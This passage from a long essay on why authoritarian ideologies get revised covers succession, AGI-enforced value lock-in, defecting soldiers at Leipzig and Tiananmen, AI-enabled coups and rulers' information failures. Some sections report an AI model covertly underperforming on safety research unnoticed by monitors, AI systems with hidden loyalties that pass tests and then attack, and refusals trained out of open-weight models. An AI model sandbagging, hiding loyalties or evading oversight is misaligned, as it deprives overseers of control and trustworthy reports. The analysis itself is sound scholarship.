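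The two estimates can be reconciled. If old age removes one dictator in five, and a cure would make no difference to the other four, then an average gain of four years means twenty extra years for each dictator who benefits. These would be the most secure ones, dictators like Stalin and Mao, whom Caplan is talking about. An expert interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that personalist rulers who have held power for twenty years most often leave by dying in office.

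Caplan replies to Sandberg that, among fully totalitarian regimes, only Pol Pot's in Cambodia ended before its leader died. That is too few cases to support a figure as precise as 80 per cent. His argument about 1953 is stronger, because Sandberg's average measures how long dictators hold office, whereas Stalin's death mattered for what the same party did the next month.

Successions are already coming later in rulers' lives. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power.

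### A model with two ways to change

A small model can show how much depends on succession. Suppose that each succession leads to a revision of the founding ideology with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. The chance that the ideology survives *n* successions unrevised is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Autocrats who die in office have ruled for 16 years on average, which makes about six successions in a century. If the chance of revision at each succession, *p*, is 0.2, the chance of no revision in a century is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. With the twelve-year reigns in Sandberg's data, there would be eight successions and the chance would be 17 per cent. The four extra years per reign would help a doctrine survive, but not by much. Over a thousand years of 16-year reigns, the chance falls to about one in a million.

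A second cause of revision is a disaster, such as a famine or a lost war, which can force a change whoever is in charge. If the chance of this happening is 10 per cent in any decade, the chance of getting through a century without it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

| Causes of revision at work | Chance of no revision in a century |
|---|---|
| Successions only | 26% |
| Successions and crises | 9% |
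| Crises only, because the ruler never dies | 35% |

An immortal ruler raises the doctrine's chance of surviving unchanged from 9 to 35 per cent, so it would still probably change. Over a thousand years, crises alone would reduce that chance to about 3 in 100,000. To give the doctrine a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, a regime would need to reduce the total risk of change to about 1 in 10,000 a year.

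Nobody has measured *p*, and the other numbers are also guesses. The answer depends most on the assumption that the two causes are independent. Treisman found that economic downturns were followed by liberalisation only if they also brought down the leader. If crises work mainly by forcing successions, a ruler who can neither die nor lose power blocks both causes, and the true figure for the last row could be far above 35 per cent.

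Regimes also differ in how likely they are to revise their doctrine at a succession. If half never do and half do so with probability 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but 52 per cent of doctrines survive six successions unrevised, twice as many as when every regime has a probability of 0.2. Caplan's complaint is another form of this point, that the most rigid regimes are lost in an average.

### How to store a founder's judgment

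Even a ruler who never aged could change his mind or fall to a coup. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* goes further and describes an institution that keeps to a set of values after everyone who wrote them is gone. Its argument has several steps, some stronger than others.

Writing preserves little of what founders think. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about technologies they never imagined, because they didn't record enough of their views. A mind holds far more, so if engineers learn to copy human brains into computers, a founder's copy could answer questions directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a newly designed AGI would probably come before brain copying and would also serve this purpose. It could spend a long time discussing edge cases with the founders and keep enough data about them to predict what they would have said about other cases.

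The stored mind must then survive without errors. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each digit. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in a hundred million. More efficient error-correcting codes exist, and similar methods can catch errors in calculation as well as storage. A fire or earthquake could damage neighbouring copies together, so the institution would also keep them on different continents. It could then lose its founding values only through a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack.

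The institution also needs AI systems whose goals match what the stored mind prescribes. Building such systems is known as the alignment problem, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say nobody has solved it. They argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, their values would only need to be close to the founders', and they could be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban faster rivals.

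The hardest stage is keeping those systems loyal as they learn. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly, but it doesn't stop a correctly running program from changing its goals in response to an argument. An AI system that governs a country has to learn about new inventions, businesses and crimes. If its values are tangled up with its other knowledge, as people's seem to be, this learning might change those values.

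The proposed answer is to keep the original AI judge in reserve. Suppose a system that has governed for fifty years wants to permit something the constitution seems to forbid. The institution starts up several fresh copies of the founding judge, none of which has lived through those fifty years. It tells each copy what it needs to know, but in a different order and with different summaries, then lets the copies argue. If they agree, that settles the question. If their answers depend on the order in which they heard the evidence, something irrelevant is influencing them. Less-informed copies can also question better-informed ones, and raise the alarm if they are sure a conclusion breaks a rule they never wanted broken.

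Some arguments might corrupt every copy exposed to them. A cautious institution could then choose a tolerable compromise and train simple systems to recognise such arguments and keep them from the judges. It could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress so that no new questions arise. As long as the institution prevented reflection, it could preserve values that would otherwise be abandoned.

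Finally, the institution has to defend itself. Machines that don't depend on sunlight can survive asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Human opponents are a bigger problem. The three writers assume an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, whose loyal AI systems do every essential job and watch everyone else.

They are most confident about storing information and defending a dominant institution. They are less confident about alignment and drift, where they know of no convincing objection but can't rule out every source of change. They find a span of millions of years most plausible, because a society could last that long by remaining completely static.

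MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, extends the same plan. A single country could do this within its own borders and wait to see whether it became dominant. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building machine armies that obey it, if each could inspect the other's. MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies, so that every possible successor would be Stalin. A ruler who did not want to live forever could instead design the next generation to agree with him.

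### What successors would lose

Deng used Mao's own phrase to argue against Mao's policies, the bishops in Rome called their correction a development of doctrine, and Franco's heirs found an amendment clause that applied even to the principles he had declared permanent. All of them claimed to be faithful to people who could no longer contradict them. An AI judge, reloaded from a saved copy, is meant to dispute such claims after the founders are gone.

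A living founder can relent, as Mao did when he withdrew his claim about 1955, but a stored judge that the institution resets after each case can't develop second thoughts over time. Relying on one would take away both the successors' freedom to say what the founder meant and the founder's own freedom to change that meaning later.

But MacAskill's comparison with summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton shows one difficulty, because the two men disagreed about what the American constitution allowed. In 1791, less than three years after it took effect, Hamilton thought it let Congress create a national bank and Madison thought it didn't. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one, having decided that years of practice had settled the question. Anyone consulting the founders would have to choose between Hamilton and Madison, and also between Madison's views in 1791 and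 in 1816.

An institution could avoid this by designating one mind, on one date, as the authority. But whoever chose the mind and the date would be deciding what the constitution meant. After that, the text would be hard to reinterpret.

Someone also has to brief the judge. A founder from 1958 who wakes in 2058 knows nothing of what happened in between, and his answer will depend on what he is told. Lawyers unable to dispute the founder's intentions would therefore fight over the summary. Giving copies of the judge different summaries and letting them confer would limit this influence, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that some arbitrariness might remain. They face a deeper problem in distinguishing a judge that has drifted from one that has merely learned something. A judge that permits what it once forbade may have been corrupted, or it may have found out that the ban was killing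 people. They reasonably answer that the distinction depends on the original goal, but this means a founder would have to decide in advance which kinds of new evidence should count.

### What the argument assumes

The most obvious assumption is that the AI is aligned. Testing can't fully establish this, because a disloyal system might behave well in every test and badly only when it recognises a situation that testers could not have produced. The usual example is a system that waits to be shown the factors of an enormous number, which are quick to check but may be impossible for any existing computer to find. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising systems whenever they receive such an unprecedented input, and reading their internal workings directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough.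 If alignment fails altogether, they expect AI systems with other goals to end up in charge, so failure wouldn't restore the human politics in which doctrines change.

A dominant institution is also hard to establish. The paper treats agreement with other powers as a much bigger obstacle than cost. A country that locked in its own constitution while rivals remained would still face foreign armies and foreign examples, which were the "outside model" in all four successful revisions. It would also be at a disadvantage if it had banned new ideas and its neighbours hadn't.

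Founders would also have to want an AGI that enforces their constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to build an institution that they themselves could never change. Few rulers have been eager to bind themselves as well as their successors, and an AGI that faithfully enforced a constitution would refuse orders from the constitution's own author if they broke its rules. A dictator might well prefer machines that simply obey him, but the succession problem would then remain unless he also stopped ageing.

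MacAskill thinks enough rulers would try. People in power have often purged rival beliefs, and rulers who expected to live for centuries would have selfish reasons to protect the existing order. A sceptic could reply that far more rulers have wanted to keep power than have wanted never to change their minds.

### Rules for changing the rules

A constitution that machines enforce can still change. If it includes a procedure for amendment, a faithful AGI would enforce that procedure too. The AGI would block a general who tried to suspend the constitution and a president who refused to accept a properly adopted amendment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that preventing revolutions is compatible with letting people change the system by voting.

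Much would depend on whether the founders told the AI to follow their words or their intentions. Franco's law called his principles permanent, while Article 10 of another law allowed Fundamental Laws to be repealed. A system trained to apply the text might have accepted the reformers' reading. A system trained to do what Franco wanted would almost certainly have rejected it, as Blas Piñar did. Founders who want their successors to be able to amend the rules would have to say so explicitly, because they couldn't count on a gap between their words and their intentions to allow it.

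Companies already write documents of this kind for AI models, though on a much smaller scale. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, and it uses the document to train them. Anthropic says it expects to revise the constitution and that parts of it will probably look mistaken in hindsight. It invites comments from the models but keeps the decision for itself. The constitution also lists a few things a model must never do, however persuasive the argument for them, and in it Anthropic asks the models not to undermine people's ability to correct or retrain them.

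The model therefore cannot change this text, but its author can. That is sensible for a technology that nobody fully understands, since the author may have made mistakes. In a state, the same arrangement would let the ruler rewrite the law whenever he liked and have machines enforce each new version. An amendment clause protects the ability to correct mistakes only if people other than the ruler can use it. Japan's constitution of 1889 would not meet this condition, because it let only the emperor propose a change.

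Those people must also be free to refuse. When China's parliament removed the limit on presidential terms in March 2018, the deputies followed the amendment procedure, and only two of them voted no. An AGI enforcing the constitution to the letter would have had no reason to object.

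## Officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers need: could AI replace them?

Xi Jinping needed the votes of the deputies who lifted China's presidential term limit in 2018, and they could have voted no. Rulers need this sort of cooperation every day. One man can't read everyone's letters, collect the taxes and hold a street against a crowd, so he relies on enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police and officials who carry out his orders. If enough of them stop enforcing an ideology, people no longer have to follow it.

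*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) distinguishes between the threat to a dictator from the population, which it calls the problem of authoritarian control, and the threat from the elites who rule with him, which it calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. By Svolik's count, 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew 205 of them, and popular uprisings overthrew 32.

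A dictator who arms soldiers to control the population also gives them the means to overthrow him. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) treats this as a bargaining problem. When the opposition is large, organised and potentially violent, only the army can defeat it, so officers can make demands. If the threat is small, they have no leverage, and if it is overwhelming, the government gives them what they ask for. In the model, the army is most likely to intervene openly when the threat is between these extremes, where each side may misjudge how far it can push the other. Svolik's book chapter *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* opens with David Hume's remark that a despot might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

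Rulers' dependence on officials and soldiers has helped produce revisions. Enforcers can refuse an order, and allies can demand a change of course in return for their support. Reformers can also offer officials a future under the new rules, as Japan's government did with bonds for the samurai and Suárez's ministers did with members of the Cortes.

Rulers' dependence on officials and soldiers can also block ideological change. Officers who had served Franco nearly ended Spain's new democracy in 1981. A reforming ruler with machine soldiers would have had less to fear from such officers. Replacing human enforcers therefore wouldn't always make a regime more rigid, but it would make change depend much more on what the ruler wanted.

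### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

By autumn 1989, crowds in the East German city of Leipzig were marching every Monday after prayers for peace. On 8 October Erich Honecker, the party leader, ordered regional party secretaries to prevent further "riots". His security minister put the whole secret police, the Stasi, on alert and told its officers to carry their sidearms. *9 October in Leipzig* describes rumours the next morning of tanks standing by and an order to shoot.

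Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999) reconstructs the plan. The police meant to stop a march from forming or, if that failed, to split it, surround the separate groups and arrest the ringleaders. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, Stasi men, soldiers and factory militia, and the party sent another 5,000 members and state employees to argue with the demonstrators. The forces had rehearsed the operation the day before.

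The police had expected up to 50,000 people, and more than 70,000 came. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched silent live pictures from Leipzig and concluded that the crowd was too big to push off the ring road. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the minister to agree that he would only protect his own men. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting regional party secretary, had telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the Politburo, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station. Hackenberg then ordered the forces to leave the marchers alone unless they attacked, and the march had passed the station by the time Krenz rang back.

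Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives a different account, in which Honecker could not be reached by phone and Hackenberg revoked the order on his own. The two versions are partly compatible, since the police and the party each had their own line to Berlin. In both, the initiative for the retreat came from Leipzig.

The militiamen were part-time fighters from local workplaces who might have met colleagues in the crowd. According to Hertle, half of the militia had already stayed at home or changed sides. Only one battalion turned up at full strength, and five other companies mustered between 40 and 58 per cent of their men. The next day, a report on police morale recorded a widespread opinion that police methods could no longer deal with the protests.

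It is hard to say how much this reluctance contributed. Hertle thinks the size of the crowd broke the authorities' will to act, and 8,000 men could hardly have moved 70,000 people without shooting. We don't know how many of the men would have fired, because nobody ordered them to. But a commander with half his militia missing has good reason not to give that order.

Honecker's colleagues removed him nine days later. On 1 December East Germany's parliament, one of the regime's own institutions, revised the founding ideology by deleting the party's leading role from the constitution. Voters put the party out of power in March 1990.

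### The general who would not take part

In Beijing that May, a much more senior officer, Xu Qinxian, objected to an order, but his objection changed very little. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force stationed about 90 miles from the capital. His story was known only in outline until late 2025, when someone posted a six-hour video of his 1990 court-martial online. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) reports that historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt that the video was genuine.

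Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a condensed English transcript. On 18 May 1989, Xu left the hospital where he was recovering from a kidney stone, and his superiors told him to send 15,000 troops, with ammunition and at least 200 armoured vehicles, to enforce martial law in Beijing by 20 May. He replied that it was a mass political movement and that the leaders should deal with it politically. He said the sides were clear in battle, but here good and bad people were mixed together. He suggested that the party and state leadership discuss the decision properly, and that the National People's Congress could discuss it too.

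One of the other generals later testified that they fell silent for about a minute: "Nobody expected words like this from Xu." Under pressure, Xu telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, but added that he would not carry it out himself.

The popular version of the story leaves out that fellow officers persuaded Xu the next day to lead the troops, and that he began issuing instructions (Torigian, 2026, *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*). None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had already decided to remove him. The army set out without him on 20 May, and Beijing's residents blocked its way. It returned under a new commander on the night of 3 June and became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

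He had many sympathisers. Seven retired generals wrote a letter asking for a peaceful solution, and most of the Politburo Standing Committee thought martial law a terrible idea. Torigian argues that they failed because the party was designed for power to flow downwards. Its veterans saw Deng as its core, so defying him meant defying the party that had given their lives meaning. The way generals were summoned may also have mattered. The historian Wu Renhua suggests that the leadership called them in one at a time to stop them from sharing their doubts.

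Yang could replace General Xu overnight, and the soldiers obeyed without Xu, as he argued at his trial they would. The authorities in Leipzig could not quickly replace half a militia, whose members could stay away without announcing anything or agreeing on a reason. The cases differed in other ways, including Honecker's weak position and the lack of Soviet support for a crackdown, but the comparison suggests that refusal protects people mainly when many enforcers refuse at once.

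### How often enforcers defect

In *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer examined forty cases between 1946 and 2014 in which nonviolent mass protest threatened a dictator and the army's response decided whether he stayed in power. They report that the type of regime and the army's past human rights abuses explain much of why some soldiers shot and others defected. They also found that officers can demand political and economic concessions for defending a ruler, and that a defection doesn't guarantee democracy. Egypt's generals, for example, deserted Hosni Mubarak in 2011 but overthrew his elected successor two years later.

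Research by the German institute GIGA compares East Germany in 1989 with Burma and Sudan. It concludes that dictators lost their armies' support when they could no longer credibly promise soldiers rewards or threaten to punish disloyalty.

Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count desertion and quietly ignoring orders as defection, along with changing sides. They report that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chance of success, and that nonviolent tactics are much more likely than violence to cause it. Two of the three were later more cautious about the second claim. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence "limited and mixed", partly because earlier studies grouped together different kinds of disloyalty. For example, soldiers may stay in barracks because they fear killing unarmed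 people, or run away because they fear dying in a civil war.

Security forces seem much less likely to defect when a government has separate forces for separate security tasks. A study summarised by Peace Science Digest estimates that the likelihood of defection during a campaign falls from 76 to 14 per cent if an average country moves from minimal to moderate specialisation of this kind. These are predictions from a statistical model, and countries with specialised forces may differ from others in ways the model doesn't account for. Still, the direction makes sense, because a government with professional riot police doesn't have to send factory workers against their neighbours.

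### If machines did the work

*Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* describes two ways that soldiers and police help keep a government aligned with human values. A government has to limit the harm it does to the people its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might otherwise overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. AI would weaken both checks if it took over the work of soldiers and police, and better surveillance might let a state break up protests before they grew large enough to matter.

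*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, so that he no longer needed anyone's support. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, and military robots might pass every security test and then attack the government that bought them. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking and designing weapons. The proposed safeguards include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

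Their argument is about seizing power, but it also applies to a ruler who already has it. In Svolik's terms, such a ruler would solve the problem of controlling the population without creating a new problem with the army. He would not need to buy anyone off, and he would have no half-empty militia to make him hesitate.

Using copies of one model would also change the pattern of refusals. Suppose that ten human commanders each have a one-in-ten chance of refusing an order, independently of one another. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one refuses, but only one chance in ten billion that all of them do. If ten identical AI systems respond identically, there is a 10 per cent chance that all refuse and a 90 per cent chance that none does. These are extremes, because real soldiers influence each other and copies facing different situations might act differently. In this example, the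 AI systems are more likely than the commanders to refuse together. But a ruler could test the order on one copy in private and retrain the model if it refused, whereas Yang Shangkun had no way to test Xu's response in advance.

A ruler who replaced these people with AI would have to trust it, however. A reader's comment under *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to take over must rely on it just when people can no longer easily keep it in check, which gives a system with its own aims an excellent opportunity to pursue them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture (2026)* applies Svolik's ideas to a more ordinary form of dependence, in which AI increases what the state can do but rulers come to depend on the systems and the companies that provide them. Dividing control among several systems helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

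To replace people entirely, AI would therefore have to make the chips, repair the machines, maintain the power supply and train the next model, as well as do the work of officials and soldiers. Until then, a ruler still needs people, though perhaps far fewer of them.

### Military automation in late 2026

Present AI systems are well short of replacing officials and soldiers. They can search intercepted messages, recognise faces, suggest targets and steer drones, but governments still need people to decide what to strike, maintain the equipment and make arrests. The officials watching Leipzig on their monitors could see what was happening, but they lacked a force able and willing to stop it.

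Even partial automation can weaken human refusal. If a government needs 800 people for a job that used to take 8,000, it can pick the most loyal and pay them well. The remaining operators may also have less room for judgement. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers work in parallel, so each had more than 86 seconds to think, but that pace would not have left time for the proper discussion among the leadership that Xu suggested.

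The United States is now reorganising its forces around such tools. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes plans for a command to unite the military's drone efforts. The memo, dated 30 November, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. The command would make autonomous weapons a permanent branch of military work, but the plan doesn't show that these weapons can already replace the people in charge of them.

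International rules are further off. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The convention they are working under covers armed conflict but not riots and similar disturbances, so it probably would not apply to a machine police force in a city like Leipzig.

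### Suppliers and models that say no

Some AI developers have tried to limit what governments may do with their systems. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one such designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

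The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Svolik's dictators have much the same worry about their generals. An elected government has a better claim to obedience than a dictator, and a company that refuses to sell on certain terms is not committing mutiny. But any state that relies on an outside supplier for part of its coercive power gives that supplier some leverage.

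Models may also act on their own objections. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. Although the work had nothing to do with policing, the behaviour resembles the quiet shirking that Gates and colleagues count as defection, and suggests a ruler can't assume that an AI system will properly carry out an order it accepts.

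Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. If other developers trained their models to do the same, and the training worked, a ruler who tried to automate repression might meet refusals like those of the Leipzig militia.

Such a refusal would protect the possibility of revision only if the model's judgement were good. A model trained to uphold Spain's constitution would have refused to help Tejero in 1981, but one trained to uphold Franco's principles would have supported Piñar in 1976. In most political crises, the two sides also disagree about what counts as "illegitimate". Developers who write a definition into a model, and can change it later, gain unelected influence over those disputes.

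At the trial, Xu's defence lawyer argued that Xu had declined to act but had passed on the order, and had neither obstructed his troops nor incited them to rebel. That distinction matters for AI, because a system that may decline orders but not obstruct them is much less dangerous than one that sabotages them or takes control to prevent them. Xu also refused openly, so his superiors knew what he objected to and could answer him. They could not do that with a model that hid its refusal by deliberately doing bad work.

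A refusal this restrained is easy to get around, as Xu's was. One safeguard in *AI-enabled coups* is for governments to buy from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's hidden loyalty can capture the state. But this also lets a government replace any single company that refuses. Refusal is then a check only if several suppliers decline for their own reasons, or if courts and legislators support the one that does. A government that dislikes every supplier's limits could also train its own model, or download an open-weight one and train the refusals out of it.

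## How rulers learn that their ideology is failing, and what AI does to that knowledge

When General Xu objected to sending troops into Beijing, he also gave his superiors information about the crowds. A ruler who replaces such officers with machines no longer hears what they think. He may not notice the loss, because dictators tend to punish people who bring bad news and so already hear little of it. But a regime can hardly revise a policy, let alone its founding ideology, if nobody in charge knows anything is wrong.

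### Silence that looks like support

People who dislike their government usually hide it while the opposition looks weak. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Each person's silence makes the opposition look weaker, which gives others a reason to keep quiet. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses preference falsification to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone.

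Suppose ten people all dislike the government. One will criticise it whatever happens. Two will speak up once two others have, and the other seven each have a different threshold, from three critics up to nine. Only the first person speaks, so the government looks secure. Then a minor insult makes one of the pair who were waiting for two critics willing to speak after just one. There are now two critics, which is enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, until all ten are speaking. Their private opinions have barely changed. Even a ruler who knew that all ten disliked him would not have predicted this unless he also knew how many critics each person needed to see before speaking.

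Officials add further errors. Their careers depend on the ruler's approval, so they report success, and their superiors make the reports sound slightly better before passing them on. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass meeting to show how popular he was, and the film shows his surprise when the crowd turned on him.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the ruler's side of this problem the dictator's dilemma in a 1998 book. A dictator can command people to worship him, but he can't find out whether they would do so without the command. Wintrobe's chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* gives the example of Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else and often entered contests while he was emperor. His position ensured that he won, so he couldn't learn from his victories how well he played.

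Wintrobe thought that repression made a dictator less secure. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) re-examines that claim with a formal model. In the model, a large police force can stop unrest early, but it also frightens people into displays of loyalty. The ruler then can't tell when he needs the police, so he may use them against a threat that doesn't exist or hold them back when the threat is real. Repression can still leave him safer on balance, even though he understands his country less well.

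### The grain reports of the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao set out to overtake British industry within fifteen years. He moved peasants into communes, which he expected to grow far more food, and sent millions of them to build dams and make steel. He had just forced senior colleagues, including Zhou Enlai, to confess to excessive caution, and provincial leaders concluded that caution was dangerous. On 8 June a commune in Henan reported a wheat harvest equivalent to about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places reported larger harvests within days. By 5 September Guangdong claimed about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, about sixty times the average Chinese yield today.

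All 22 provinces listed in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) exaggerated their harvests in 1958, by amounts ranging from 13 per cent in Jilin to 308 per cent in Shandong. Mao and his colleagues knew that officials were exaggerating and tried to correct for it. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tonnes after allowing for false reports, and 375 million at worst. The real figure was about 200 million.

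Mao now worried about what to do with the surplus. At his suggestion, the government took land out of grain production, and the area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The harvest fell by 15 per cent that year, but the state collected more grain than before and exported a net 4.16 million tonnes, the most in two decades. In *China's Great Leap*, An, Li and Yang (2001) report that output fell by another 16 per cent in 1960, and they cite estimates ranging from 18 to 30 million premature deaths over the three years of famine.

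Other sources of information had disappeared. The government had closed the private grain markets, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage, and newspapers were printing the records. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, complained to Mao about the false reports, and Mao purged him.

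Fan and his co-authors think the central government did not grasp the scale of the famine until late 1960. They infer what each level of government knew from what it did with its grain. Provincial officials were already selling more grain back to the worst-hit peasants in 1959, but the central government's transfers did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. This is good evidence that the two levels behaved differently, but it can't fully separate ignorance from indifference, because a government that knew about the famine but cared more about industry would also have exported grain. A few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The leadership told local officials to deal with the problem, and a few months later the officials reported that they had.

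The central government contributed to the error, as did Mao's subordinates. From 1958 it set its own grain targets for most counties, and *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) describes all of them as unrealistically high. The leaders already believed that collective farming would transform output, which An et al. treat as a premise taken from Soviet ideology, so the false reports confirmed what they expected. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2010) puts more weight on a planning system that could not easily gather or respond to news of a bad harvest. It calculates that China grew almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that more people died in the regions that produced more per head.

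China's leaders eventually learned the truth. Mao sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to see what was happening, and his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, spent two months in rural Hunan in 1961. The government then imported grain and cut its demands on the peasants, and deaths fell sharply. But it kept the communes, which still existed when Mao died.

### Why a frightened ruler picks worse advisers

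Mao chose the officials who misled him. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model why a rational dictator might surround himself with people who can't tell him the truth.

In the model, a ruler is sometimes vulnerable and sometimes safe, and doesn't know which. He can protect himself with a costly precaution, so he appoints an adviser to tell him when he needs it. The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, and it runs from one half (pure guesswork) to 1. An adviser who sees danger can warn the ruler and collect a wage *w*. Or he can say that all is well, hope that the ruler falls, and collect a reward *R* from the opposition. If he has misread the situation and the ruler survives, he suffers a punishment π. With *q* as the probability that the ruler is vulnerable, the adviser betrays him if

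*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − θ) / (*q*θ)] × (*w* + π).

Suppose a ruler is vulnerable half the time, and his adviser earns a wage of 1 and faces a punishment of 3 if he betrays the ruler and the ruler survives. An adviser who judges the ruler's vulnerability correctly 60 per cent of the time will betray him only for a reward above 3.7. One who is right 90 per cent of the time needs only a reward above 1.4, because he can be almost sure that the ruler is in danger and won't be around to punish him. Competent advisers are therefore less loyal, even if they are no more dishonest than others.

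Repression makes this trade-off harsher over time. A ruler who kills his defeated rivals faces fewer challenges for a while, but he gains a reputation for killing that will make whoever overthrows him afraid to leave him alive. Because he has more to lose, he favors loyalty over competence and makes more mistakes. He can't undo his reputation, so he has no reason to stop killing rivals. Egorov and Sonin say he ends up in an "informational bubble".

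Their historical examples are a weaker part of the case. The examples, which include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands and Putin's war, are all disasters, so they can't show how often repressive rulers avoid one. The same economists' survey of research, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), has better evidence. One study it covers found that the Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of the Chinese elite with mediocre people. Another found that the party later avoided the trap by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them on results, although a third found that connections still mattered a great deal at the very top.

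Franco brought in capable economic reformers in the late 1950s, some twenty years into his rule, which might seem to be a counterexample. Egorov and Sonin reply that he had drastically reduced repression by then. If they are right, sparing the losers of a power struggle does more than win their consent to a revision. A ruler who expects to survive losing power can also risk having advisers who might tell him that the ideology needs revising.

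### Learning from richer neighbours

A ruler whose officials lie to him can still compare his country with others. In his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Bryan Caplan argues that the existence of freer countries was probably the most important reason new leaders moderated totalitarian regimes. People in those countries were visibly richer and happier. Ordinary Soviet citizens learned this slowly, but senior officials travelled abroad, so the people best placed to change the system were the first to lose faith in it.

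Seeing other countries can help rulers recognize that their ideology is failing. China's leaders sent officials abroad in 1978, as Japan's had done with the Iwakura Mission. In September 1989 Boris Yeltsin, then a member of the new Soviet parliament, visited a Houston supermarket and later wrote that it made him despair for the Soviet people. But the party leadership had removed him from its ranks two years earlier, so he already had reason to oppose it. Travellers also differ in what they conclude, and Kim Jong Un's Swiss schooling did not make him a reformer.

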